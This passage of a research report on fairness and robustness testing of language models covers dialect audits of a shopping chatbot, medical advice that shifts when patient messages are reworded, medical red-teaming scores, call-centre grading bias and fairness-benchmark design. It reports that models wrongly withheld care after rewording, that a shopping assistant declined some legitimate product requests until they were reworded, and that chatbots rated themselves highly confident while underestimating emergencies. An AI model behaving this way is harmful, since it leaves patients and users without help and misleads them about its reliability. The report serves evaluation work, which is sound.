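Ziems and colleagues had 72 people check about 19,000 pairs of sentences in their own dialects. Of the 92 rules with enough examples to score, 74 were more than 95 percent accurate. Whole sentences were less accurate because one sentence can contain several changes. If a sentence contains eight changes and each is correct 95 percent of the time, the chance that all eight are correct is about 66 percent. In a separate check on a set of questions, speakers accepted 82.7 percent of the Chicano English versions and 66.1 percent of the Indian English ones.

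Annotators checked some dialects much less than others. Twenty-nine of them spoke Chicano English, but only one spoke urban African American English and none spoke Singaporean English. Rufus did significantly worse on Singaporean English in every comparison, so the audit's most consistent result comes from text that no native speaker had validated.

The program also changes prompts more for some dialects than for others. The atlas lists 76 features of Appalachian English that are rare or more common, and 32 of Chicano English. Many of the Chicano English prompts came out identical to the originals, so it is unsurprising that Rufus handled them about as well. Some Appalachian English prompts were changed so much that the auditors thought the meaning was lost and generated them again. A ranking of dialects by error rate would partly reflect how many changes the program made for each.

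Real speakers also choose how much dialect to use, depending on the situation. *VALUE* (2022), which presents an earlier version of the program, warns that synthetic text cannot fully capture this. Someone who says "this jacket machine washable?" to a friend might include "is" when writing to a chatbot, or might type only "machine washable?"

Multi-VALUE also leaves out most differences in vocabulary. *AI chatbots are 'alarmingly' biased against dialect speakers* (Burke, 2025) describes a radio presenter who called Derby City Council's AI assistant on air. The assistant struggled with local words such as "mardy" (complaining), which rules about verbs would not test.

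Harvey and colleagues accept most of these limits. They consider text from real speakers the best option and offer Multi-VALUE as a substitute for outsiders who can't afford it. They prefer Multi-VALUE to asking a language model to imitate a dialect, because language models exaggerate dialect features. They treat the audit's program-generated prompts as evidence only of bias against text in these dialects, though they think prompts written by people could provide evidence of bias against Black Americans or Singaporeans. They also oppose companies using such tools in place of real participants when designing products.

 

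Koenecke, one of the three auditors, later ran the same program on a much larger scale with four other researchers at Cornell and Apple. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025), they translated tens of thousands of test questions and gave them to three language models. The table shows the percentage each model answered correctly on two of the question sets. BoolQ consists of real Google queries, and MMLU covers 57 subjects from accounting to religion.

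| Questions and model | Standard American | African American | Singaporean |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, Gemma 2B | 71.3 | 67.7 | 66.5 |
| BoolQ, Mistral 7B | 85.4 | 82.6 | 79.8 |
| BoolQ, GPT-4o-mini | 87.7 | 85.8 | 84.6 |
| MMLU, Gemma 2B | 34.1 | 34.2 | 34.1 |
| MMLU, Mistral 7B | 61.3 | 59.5 | 58.5 |
| MMLU, GPT-4o-mini | 71.5 | 69.2 | 68.7 |

Most of the drops are between two and six points. The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 20 percent, counts only questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English. On that measure, Gemma lost 21.6 points on MMLU in Singaporean English. Its overall accuracy did not change, because it gained as many correct answers on other questions as it lost. A model that often guesses will show a drop like this after any rewording, so the overall figures are a better guide to unfairness.

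Pan and colleagues also applied rules one at a time. The three they singled out as most damaging were dropping the verb "to be", using "y'all", and using "it" for "there", as in "It's some food in the fridge". On questions where one of these rules applied, that rule alone accounted for at least 45 percent of the loss from the full dialect. The missing verb is thus a problem for other models as well as Rufus, but their losses of a few points are far smaller than Rufus's jump from 6 to 69 percent. Something particular to Rufus may have made the problem worse, perhaps its method for choosing between answering a question and searching for products.

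Pan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lin and colleagues in which African American English written by people lowered performance more than Multi-VALUE's version did. If the same is true of shopping questions, the audit understated the problem. People's own writing also differs in vocabulary and spelling, so the larger drop may not come from grammar, but the user still gets a worse answer.

For *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024), Fleisig and colleagues gave two OpenAI models real text in ten varieties of English and asked native speakers to rate the replies. According to Burke, replies to the less prestigious varieties were 18 percent worse for stereotyping and 15 percent worse for condescension than replies to American or British English. The researchers' summary, AIhub's *Linguistic bias in ChatGPT* (2024), adds that the models understood those varieties less well. These findings support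 the direction of the Rufus result, though the text came from other settings and the models were older.

In *A Multi-Agent Framework for Mitigating Dialect Biases in Privacy Policy Question-Answering Systems*, Klisura, Bernaga Torres and colleagues (2025) tried translating users' questions into standard English before answering them. The questions were about how apps use personal data. One prompt had a model translate the question, a second had it answer, and a third had it check the answer against the original wording. With worked examples in the prompts, this reduced GPT-4o-mini's largest gap in scores between varieties of English from 0.058 to 0.019, on a scale from 0 to 1, and barely changed its score on standard English. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap grew slightly.

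Klisura and colleagues generated their dialect questions with Multi-VALUE, so the translator only had to undo a known set of rules. Lin and colleagues found that asking a model to translate first still left significant gaps. A fix that works on rule-generated text needs a separate trial with real speakers before a company relies on it.

### After Rufus

Amazon replaced Rufus in May 2026 with an assistant called Alexa for Shopping. The Daily Upside's *Amazon Retires Shopping Chatbot Rufus, Handing Role to Alexa Instead* repeats Amazon's figure of more than 300 million shoppers using Rufus in 2025. The audit did not measure how often shoppers write in the dialects it tested, so it can't be used to estimate how many of them got a worse answer because of their dialect.

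The audit's error rates do not apply to the new assistant, but the jacket problem could still occur. According to Modern Retail's *Why Amazon discontinued its AI-powered Rufus chatbot for Alexa shopping agent*, shoppers can now ask questions in Amazon's main search bar. The software must therefore tell questions from searches, which Rufus got wrong when the verb was missing. Amazon may have fixed this in the redesign, or the shared search bar may have made the two harder to tell apart.

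No one seems to have repeated the dialect audit on Alexa for Shopping. Burke's December 2025 article quotes Harvey on the Rufus findings but includes no reply from Amazon. News 12 covered a different outside test of the new assistant, in which researchers asked for products made in the United States. They said that it at first declined some of these requests, then produced results when they reworded them. Amazon disputed the report's conclusions. The test did not involve dialect, but it gives some reason to think that wording still affects the assistant's answers.

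Harvey and colleagues point out that an outside audit does not oblige a company to explain itself or change anything. Amazon had some knowledge of the method, since three of the researchers who built Multi-VALUE worked there. The auditors published their questions, the code that alters the prompts, and links to most of the products, so Amazon or anyone else with the app could ask Alexa for Shopping the same questions.

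## Medical advice when patients' messages are reworded

A patient who gets the wrong answer from a medical chatbot may stay at home with an illness that needs treatment. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models give patients the same advice when a message is reworded but its medical facts stay the same. In one message, a woman taking drugs for melanoma, a skin cancer, reports a rash and asks whether it is a side effect. A dramatic rewording begins "Oh god", and an uncertain one begins "I think".

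The messages came from two collections. OncQA pairs questions from cancer patients with case summaries written by OpenAI's GPT-4, and r/AskaDocs contains posts from a Reddit forum where people describe symptoms to doctors. The researchers removed cases in which the patient's sex matters medically, such as ovarian or prostate cancer. This left 61 cancer cases and 147 posts.

The researchers altered each message in nine ways. A small language model, Llama-3-8B, swapped or removed the patient's gender, or added dramatic or uncertain wording. Simple programs inserted typos or extra spaces, turned full stops into exclamation marks, or put everything in upper or lower case. Some changes imitate how particular groups of patients write. Typos and extra spaces, for example, represent people with limited English or little experience with computers.

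GPT-4, two sizes of Meta's Llama-3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med answered each message three times in free text. Llama-3-8B then extracted yes-or-no answers to three questions, and the researchers checked its work by hand:

- Should the patient manage the problem at home?
- Should the patient come in to see a clinician?
- Should the patient get a test, a referral or some other medical resource?

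The researchers had clinicians' answers for 80 percent of the cancer cases and 60 percent of the posts, and used these as the reference.

### Three measures from one rewording

Rewording a patient's message provides evidence about a model's reliability, safety and fairness. If the advice changes, the model is unreliable on that message. If the change withholds care that the clinicians thought the patient needed, it is also a safety failure. If such changes happen more often to patients of one sex, the model is unfair. Gourabathina and colleagues measured all three, after subtracting the changes that occurred when they asked about the unaltered message again.

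These measures can give conflicting results. Suppose 100 women and 100 men all need an appointment, and three models advise them before and after their messages are reworded. In the table, a patient gains an appointment if the advice changes from "stay at home" to "come in", and loses one if it changes the other way.

| Model | Women who gain / lose an appointment | Men who gain / lose an appointment | Advice changed | Needed appointment lost | Gap in losses, women minus men |
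|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 / 2 | 12 / 2 | 14% | 2% | 0 |
| B | 0 / 6 | 0 / 6 | 6% | 6% | 0 |
| C | 0 / 5 | 0 / 1 | 3% | 3% | 4 points |

Model C changes its advice least often but is the only model that does worse for women. Model B treats the sexes equally but does the most harm. Model A is the least reliable, although most of its changes are improvements and its accuracy rises by ten points. Four of its patients still lose an appointment they needed, which its accuracy alone would not show.

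### How the advice changed

The table below covers the question about managing at home. Each figure is the increase, in percentage points, over the rate for repeated, unaltered messages. The last column includes only changes that contradicted the clinicians.

| Rewording | Answer changed | Changed to self-management | Wrongly changed to self-management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic wording | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
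| Uncertain wording | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Upper case | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

All of these increases were statistically significant except the 1.0-point increase for typos. Rewording also increased how often the models wrongly withdrew advice to see a clinician, by up to 3.6 points, and advice to get a test or other resource, by up to 2.3 points.

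MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reported that self-management suggestions rose by 7 to 9 percent, but in the paper that range covers answers that changed in either direction. If the first two columns are both shares of all cases, as the paper's definitions suggest, subtracting one from the other gives the changes towards more care. For dramatic wording, these changes were 6.4 points, almost equal to the changes towards self-management. For typos, about 6 of the 7 points were towards more care. For lower case, nearly all the change was towards self-management.

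Dramatic wording therefore made the advice most erratic, but writing in lower case shifted it more in one direction. Changes in opposite directions also help explain why overall accuracy stayed about the same, as Gourabathina and colleagues report, even though care was wrongly withheld more often.

### Women and men

When messages contained extra spaces, the models made about 7 percent more errors for women than for men. On the question about seeing a clinician, most rewordings changed the advice more often for women, and women more often lost the recommendation for a visit they needed. On the question about managing at home, several rewordings changed the advice more often for men, but the models wrongly told women to look after themselves more often than men.

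The women and men in these collections were different people with different illnesses. If more of the women's messages described borderline cases, the advice they received would change more often even if the models ignored sex. Swapping the gender in the same message avoids this problem. But the averages in the table above combine women rewritten as men with men rewritten as women, so they can't show which sex got less care.

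The researchers also removed the gender markers and asked each model to guess the patient's sex. The best model was right only 55 percent of the time. The advice still differed between patients the models guessed were women and those they guessed were men. In the cancer cases, GPT-4 did not recommend urgent action for any of the patients it guessed were women. This could mean that it treats women's symptoms as less serious, or that it guesses "male" when a case looks serious.

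### Conversations

To test conversations, the researchers had models diagnose 1,333 cases from medical exam questions and dermatology, with copies of GPT-4 playing doctor and patient. In conversations with several questions, the seven rewordings tested lowered diagnostic accuracy by an average of 7.6 percentage points. Where accuracy already differed between men and women, the gap tended to remain after the rewording.

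Conversation itself seems to have made little difference, since accuracy fell by 7.5 points even when the models read the same cases as ordinary written descriptions. Gourabathina and colleagues nevertheless conclude that conversation amplifies the problem, and MIT News repeats this. The switch from giving advice to naming a disease is a likelier reason for the contrast with the first experiment, where overall accuracy held steady. Oddly, changes as different as capital letters and a swapped gender all had similar effects, between 5 and 9 points. The way the researchers processed the altered cases might have contributed to this.

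### Whether the medical facts stayed the same

Some of the paper's examples cast doubt on the alterations. In the "gender removed" version of the melanoma case, the gender field remains and reads "male", although the patient was a woman. In the extra-space example, the word "male" appears in the middle of sentences. This may be a typesetting error, but if the word was in the data, the extra-space test, which produced the 7 percent gap between women and men, also changed the patient's apparent sex.

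Uncertain wording can change what a message means. A patient who writes "I think I've developed a rash" is expressing doubt about whether there is a rash, so a careful doctor might give different advice than if the patient had written "I've developed a rash."

In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared how models and people respond to such rewording. Their 800 texts included cases with changes to gender or style and cases that GPT-4 had rewritten as conversations or summaries. Three people answered the three treatment questions for each text, and nobody saw two versions of the same case. The 36 participants were American medical students, so the results may not apply to experienced doctors.

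The students often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for several raters, was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, and almost always lower than agreement among the models. If half of all answers are "yes", a kappa of 0.3 means that two students give different answers 35 percent of the time, even when they read the same text. A model's "error" may therefore sometimes be an answer that another clinician would have given.

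*The MedPerturb Dataset* nevertheless concludes that people's answers were steadier than models' when gender or style changed. It measures steadiness with mutual information, which is how much the answer to the original message helps to predict the answer to the altered one. This measure penalises a model that always gives the same answer. A model that answered "no" to self-management for every patient, before and after the rewording, would be perfectly steady, but its mutual information would be zero because there is no variation to predict. The models in the study came close to this, as they almost never recommended self-management and almost always recommended tests or other resources.

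Changing the format affected the students' recommendations more than the models', which hardly changed overall. After reading AI-written summaries, the students recommended self-management over 30 percent more often and medical resources about 20 percent less often. They also agreed with each other less.

This does not mean that the models did better. In the simulated conversations, the patient revealed only what the doctor asked about, so a summary could leave out an important symptom. The right advice might then be different, and a model that gave the same advice as before would be consistent but could be wrong.

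### A comparison with practising doctors

The models in both studies are old. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five somewhat newer ones and replaced the students with ten physicians averaging 12 years' experience. The majority answer of three physicians on the original message counted as correct. GPT-4o got 91.7 percent of the original cases right and the physicians got 90.5 percent, but dramatic wording lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points.

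Experienced doctors are also an imperfect standard. If each physician's vote counted towards the majority, the physicians' score of 90.5 percent means the three disagreed on more than a quarter of the questions.

Some rewordings might have altered the medical facts, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. The table shows the change in accuracy on these cases in percentage points, averaged over gender and tone changes.

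| | Manage at home | See a clinician | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| GPT-4o | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |

The physicians' advice looks consistent here partly because the researchers chose cases on which it had been consistent. The models' results are more informative because they show the models changing their advice where the physicians saw no reason to. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, was among the most consistent, although it was the least accurate on the original messages.

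The models in *Sense and Sensitivity* recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and rewording often made this worse. But in the 2025 study, rewording increased the number of patients wrongly told to stay at home. The two studies used different models, and the earlier one extracted the models' answers from free text. The finding that wording affects medical advice has held up, but whether it leads to too much care or too little seems to depend on the model and how researchers ask. Gourabathina and colleagues cautioned in 2025 that they did not claim any particular change would reliably recur.

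### A consumer product

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises the public on medical questions, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave it 60 case descriptions in 16 versions each in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department.

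In some versions of the messages, a relative or friend played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, such remarks raised the share of responses with a changed urgency level from 3.3 to 13.3 percent. Of the 40 changed responses, including those without such a remark, 21 moved towards less urgent care and 19 towards more. Of the 32 that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range the physicians considered acceptable, so the changes were a reliability problem but, in these cases, rarely a safety problem.

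When a 27-year-old wrote about having thought of taking a lot of pills, the product showed a crisis helpline banner in all 16 versions. The banner disappeared from all 16 when the researchers added normal laboratory results, even though such results don't make suicidal thoughts less dangerous.

The fairness result was inconclusive. ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency for 17.0 percent of Black patients and 14.3 percent of white patients. The data are compatible with a true difference anywhere from about 8 percentage points in favour of Black patients to 14 percentage points against them. The study also found no significant effect of sex.

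Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the product recommended too little urgency in 52 percent of its responses to emergencies. That figure comes from four case descriptions, two about asthma and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The product made no such errors on four textbook emergencies, including stroke. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that forcing the product to choose from a list also affected the result.

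Chatbots' confidence ratings may be little use for choosing which answers a person should check, which is how Texas uses confidence ratings for essays. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence "high" 95.6 percent of the time, including in all 23 cases where they underestimated an emergency.

### Zero scores in a medical red-teaming test

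In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of failures. Three clinicians wrote scenarios on subjects from drug interactions to privacy and billing, and the researchers gave 690 of them to 11 models. Many scenarios had missing context, conflicting details or altered demographic information. Each response received a score from 0 to 1. The table shows seven of the models.

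| Model | Mean score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| X-BAI | 0.984 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 0.979 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.973 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.948 | 0.47 |
| CALM v3 | 0.926 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.887 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.791 | 0.00 |

Claude Opus 4.1 had the third-highest mean score but failed completely on at least one safety-critical scenario. A single zero lowers the mean of 690 scores by less than 0.002, so the mean barely reflects such a failure. Feier and colleagues argue that the lowest scores and the spread of scores are better guides to clinical risk than the mean.

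The lowest score is an unreliable way to rank models, though, because it can depend on one response. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, ties with GPT-5 by this measure. The number of very low scores, and whether they recur when the tester repeats the question, would be more useful.

Feier and colleagues also report that robust models were not always fair, as some that were robust to adversarial changes were less stable when the patient's demographic details changed. Across the fairness scenarios, such changes produced "10–20% error amplification". For a model that was wrong 5 percent of the time, a 20 percent increase could mean an error rate of 6 percent if the increase is relative, or 25 percent if it is in percentage points. The paper gives no figures showing which individual models were robust but unfair.

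The evidence has other weaknesses. The researchers all work for John Snow Labs, a company that sells medical AI software. The scenarios were invented, and GPT-5, one of the models under test, did the initial scoring. People reviewed about 10 percent of the responses, including all the high-risk ones, so someone probably checked the zeros on safety-critical scenarios. The reviewers found that GPT-5 had scored sympathetic answers too highly when they left out a necessary safety step. It had also missed cases where a model changed its recommendation after a demographic change, without a medical reason. Similar errors could remain in the responses that nobody reviewed.

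## Fairness tests on an automated call-centre reviewer

Call centres grade their staff, known as agents, on how they handle calls. Supervisors usually review fewer than 5 percent of calls by hand, so some companies now use language models to read and grade the transcripts. The grades can affect an agent's pay and promotion. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) tested whether irrelevant information about an agent or a call changed the grades.

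The researchers, from the company Observe.AI, gave 18 models 3,000 real transcripts from 12 fields, including finance and healthcare. The models answered yes-or-no questions such as "Did the agent greet the customer?" and rated their confidence in each answer. They also wrote coaching notes, with one score for what the agent did well and another for what needed improvement. All scores ran from 0 to 100.

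### Changes to the transcripts

The study covers 13 dimensions in three groups. For identity, the researchers changed signs of the agent's gender, ethnicity, religion or disability. They varied ethnicity and religion either by changing only the name (from "Daniel" to "Imran", for example) or by also adding a phrase such as "Inshallah" or "Gracias".

To vary the context, the researchers left the conversation unchanged and added information before it, such as that the agent was a trainee, the customer was a VIP, the agent's past scores had fallen from 90 to 75, or it was raining. To vary the style, they made the agent more formal, polite, direct or sympathetic.

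Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 checked whether the altered transcripts kept their meaning. It rejected 20 percent of the ethnicity and religion versions and 5 percent of the style versions. Human auditors then judged that at least 98 percent of the remaining versions had kept their meaning.

Claude Sonnet 4 was also one of the models tested, and it scored as the fairest. It had already removed the versions that it read differently from the originals, which may have improved its own score. The human audit doesn't rule this out, because it covered only the versions Claude had accepted.

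Some of the paper's examples also change more than one attribute. To vary gender, the paper replaces "Michael" with "Priya", which changes the apparent ethnicity too. If the grade flipped, the test would not show whether gender or ethnicity caused the change.

### Flips and score shifts

The flip rate is how often the yes-or-no answer differs between two versions of a transcript. When a dimension has more than two versions, the researchers compare every pair. For example, five religions make ten pairs. If a model answers "yes" for four religions and "no" for the fifth, four pairs disagree, so the flip rate for that transcript is 40 percent.

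The researchers average the absolute difference in scores between two versions. Neither this average nor the flip rate shows who benefits. If changing "he" to "she" makes 50 agents lose a "yes" and 50 others gain one, the flip rate is the same as if all 100 had lost one.

The table gives the average flip rate across the 18 models. The first row is for unchanged transcripts that the models graded again.

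| Change | Answers that flipped (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.8 |
| Ethnicity, name only | 6.0 |
| Religion, name only | 6.3 |
| Gender | 6.8 |
| Politeness | 6.9 |
| Formality | 7.1 |
| Directness | 7.6 |
| Past scores | 9.0 |
| Religion, name and phrases | 9.2 |
| Customer profile | 9.6 |
| Ethnicity, name and phrases | 9.7 |
| Earlier coaching notes | 16.4 |

Names alone had a small effect, perhaps because developers have trained models to ignore them. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues conclude that bias persists when the agent's language signals ethnicity or religion. But the versions with those signals also contain extra words, which might themselves change the answers. To separate the two explanations, a tester could insert an equally long phrase with no link to any group and count how many answers flip.

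Earlier coaching notes had the largest effect, and moved the improvement score by an average of 25.6 points, compared with 3.5 for gender. An agent who once received a bad review could therefore keep getting bad reviews for calls that would otherwise have passed.

Accuracy was a poor guide to fairness. GPT-5 mini agreed with human graders on about 81 percent of the original transcripts and GPT-4o mini on about 79 percent, but their flip rates were 6.3 and 10.9 percent respectively.

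### Regrading the same transcript

Language models often generate text partly at random, so a grade can change even when the transcript doesn't. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues therefore had each model grade the original transcripts several times with the same prompt and settings, which gave a baseline for run-to-run variation. Gourabathina and colleagues used the same kind of control for medical advice.

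The baseline separates two models whose flip rates look almost identical:

| Model | Flip rate after changes (%) | Flip rate with no change (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 10.57 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.88 | 9.00 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the same answer every time it regraded an unchanged transcript, so when its answer changed on an edited transcript, the edit was almost certainly the cause. This is clear evidence of bias, which the paper defines as information irrelevant to the agent's performance affecting the grade. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer nearly as often on unchanged transcripts as on edited ones, so most of its changes could be random.

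The two faults need different remedies. A company using DeepSeek-R1 could grade each call several times and take the majority answer, which would remove much of the randomness. Repeated grading with Claude 3.5 Haiku would produce the same biased answer each time.

Even for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figure is an average over all 13 dimensions, including past scores and coaching notes, so it does not measure bias against any one group. The baseline also doesn't show whether a model is reacting to ethnicity or to any small edit. Replacing "John" with another common English name would help tell these apart. If that flipped as many answers as replacing "John" with "Sathya", the model would be sensitive to small edits rather than prejudiced.

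Subtracting the baseline from the flip rate gives only a rough estimate of bias, which is 10.57 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 1.88 for DeepSeek-R1. Suppose a model answers "yes" to the original transcript with probability p and to the altered one with probability q. Two gradings of the original disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). A grading of the original and a grading of the altered version disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). The table shows these probabilities for three made-up cases.

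| Chance of "yes", original | Chance of "yes", altered | Baseline | Flip rate | Flip rate minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 32% | 32% | 0 |
| 90% | 60% | 18% | 42% | +24 points |
| 60% | 90% | 48% | 42% | −6 points |

Subtraction works in the top row, where the change has no effect. In the other two rows, the change moves the chance of a "yes" by 30 points, but the corrected figure is 24 points in one direction and below zero in the other. In the bottom row, the altered version gets steadier answers than the original, which hides the bias. DeepSeek-R1's small remainder therefore doesn't show that it is nearly unbiased.

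A tester can avoid this problem by grading both versions many times and comparing how often each gets a "yes". In both cases the rates would differ by 30 points, and the tester could see which version did better.

Score differences need a baseline too. A model that gives every agent either 70 or 80 at random would show an average absolute difference of 5 points between two identical transcripts, because positive and negative differences don't cancel out.

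### Fairness instructions

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues also added fairness instructions to the prompts of eight models. The flip rate fell for seven, by between 1.3 and 4.2 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4's rate fell by nearly half, from 5.4% to about 2.9%. The rate for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model with the clearest bias, rose by 0.3 points, although its scores moved less than before.

A lower flip rate could also mean that the longer prompt made a model more consistent on every transcript. To tell whether bias had fallen, a company would need to measure the baseline again with the new prompt. The researchers call this part of their work preliminary.

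### Writing the test down

A company that wants to repeat such a test after every software update has to record exactly what it did. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for this purpose, CAFFE, which adapts the test-case format of an international software testing standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119. The table shows CAFFE's main fields, filled in for an invented test of a call-centre reviewer.

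| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prompt intent | Decide whether the agent acknowledged the customer's concern |
| Context and history | No earlier conversation |
| Prompts | 1,000 transcripts, each with the agent named Daniel and then Imran |
| Expected fairness level | Same answer for at least 98 percent of transcripts |
| Actual fairness level | 92 percent |
| Status | Fail |
| Test environment | Model version and settings, including how random its output is |

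With this format, the tester must state the threshold before seeing the result, and someone else can rerun the test. But the form has no field for run-to-run variation. A model that gives the same answer to an unchanged transcript only 91 percent of the time, as DeepSeek-R1 did, would almost certainly fail this test even if it ignored names completely. The company should add the number of repeats and the model's baseline consistency on unchanged transcripts to the form.

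CAFFE can also generate the prompts. It starts from 1,508 stereotypes, each recorded as a topic and two groups, such as emotional sensitivity (the topic) and gay men and straight men (the groups). A language model turns these into pairs of prompts that differ only in the group named. The software then measures how similar the two replies are in meaning, and the pair fails if the similarity is below the tester's threshold.

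With a similarity threshold of 0.9 out of 1, GPT-4o mini failed 75 percent of 10,858 pairs, and two smaller models failed 89 and 93 percent. These rates depend heavily on the oracle, the check that decides whether a pair passes. Parziale and colleagues got them using latent semantic analysis, which compares texts based on which words tend to occur together. When they used a measure based on BERT instead, GPT-4o mini failed at most 6.3 percent.

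Parziale and colleagues chose latent semantic analysis largely because it flagged the most pairs. That does not necessarily make it the best method for detecting unfairness, because some of the flagged pairs may be fair. A chatbot asked the same question twice will often word its answers differently, and the paper does not report how many identical prompts would have failed. Parziale and colleagues acknowledge that different replies can both be appropriate, and they leave the final judgement to the tester.

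### When equal answers are wrong

In one of CAFFE's example pairs, the first prompt is a question about how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men, and the second is the same question about straight men. A good answer about gay men might discuss homophobia, which would be out of place in the answer about straight men. A model that gave the same reply to both would pass the test but be less informative.

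Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, make a general case against tests that always require equal outputs. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as unfair. Such benchmarks can reward mistakes such as Google's Gemini producing pictures of racially diverse Nazis, or Anthropic's Claude replying that the American military had the same fitness requirements for men and women.

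The law sometimes requires or permits different treatment. In the United States, compulsory military service would apply to men but not women, and a synagogue hiring a director to plan its policies may restrict its search to Jews. A shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. Culture can matter too, for example when someone asks whether a Lakota or a white American should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party.

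In medicine, the right advice can depend on a patient's sex, which is why Gourabathina and colleagues left some cases out of their tests.

Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the correct answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. They calculate two scores:

- Difference awareness = correct distinctions ÷ all questions that call for a distinction
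- Contextual awareness = correct distinctions ÷ (correct distinctions + distinctions made where the groups should be treated alike)

Suppose a model correctly distinguishes the groups in 600 of the 1,000 questions that require it, and wrongly distinguishes them in 200 of the other 1,000. Its difference awareness is 0.60. Its contextual awareness is 0.75, because 600 of the 800 times it distinguished the groups were correct. A model that always treats groups alike has a difference awareness of zero, although it would get perfect scores on many older benchmarks.

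The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two established fairness benchmarks but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

Instructions to be unbiased lowered difference awareness in almost every case. One model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation but, when told to be fair, answered that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged distinctions also led the models to make them where they shouldn't.

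The fairness instructions in the call-centre study could have had a similar side effect, and the flip rate would not have revealed it because it counts every change in a grade as a fault. Suppose the model is grading whether an agent replied promptly, and the employer allows extra time for agents who use screen readers, software that reads text aloud to blind people. After a slow reply, the grade should change from "no" to "yes" when the transcript mentions the screen reader. A model that made this allowance would have a higher flip rate than one that did not.

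*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models may be able to recognise such differences but default to equal treatment because it is easier. It tests a prompt that has the model first identify any relevant differences between the groups and then make its decision. This prompt improved results for ten models on four benchmarks. The improvement fits the proposed explanation but doesn't prove it, since breaking a task into steps might help for other reasons.

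### Choosing the expected answer

Testers can still use invariance tests despite these objections, but they have to choose the expected relation between outputs for each dimension, and sometimes for each question. CheckList's directional tests already allow this, and Tan and colleagues needed to do it for reclaimed slurs, where the right output depends on the speaker.

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues accept that an agent's style, such as warmth, may affect the coaching notes but should not affect the answer to whether the agent solved the problem. The table extends this distinction to other cases.

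| Change | Question | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's name | Did the agent greet the customer? | Same answer |
| Warmer apology | Did the agent solve the problem? | Same answer |
| Warmer apology | Did the agent acknowledge the customer's concern? | "Yes" must not become "no" |
| Screen reader mentioned | Did the agent reply promptly? | Allow the extra time that the employer has agreed |

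Who should make the choice depends on the kind of question. Wang and colleagues distinguish descriptive tests, which have a factual answer, from normative tests, which depend on values. A lawyer can determine whether the law requires an employer to accommodate a disabled agent. One of the researchers had legal training and collected the legal cases in their benchmark by hand.

How much extra time is fair, beyond any legal minimum, is a question of values. The employer should decide it and take responsibility for the decision, because it sets the grading criteria and uses the grades. Software testers and the company that built the language model have no special authority on the question. The employer should also consult the agents, including disabled agents, because they know which delays the software causes and a wrong grade harms them. Tan and colleagues give experts and advocates this role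 in setting a system's requirements.

Wang and colleagues ask the designers of normative tests to state the values behind the tests so that others can object. In a call centre, the designers would write the expected result for each question into the test case and show it to the agents before the software grades their calls.

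## Repeating one prompt to measure how often safety fails

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues regraded unchanged transcripts to separate random changes from bias. In safety testing, random changes matter in themselves, because a chatbot that refuses a dangerous request 95 times in 100 answers it the other five, and a tester who asks only once will probably see a refusal.

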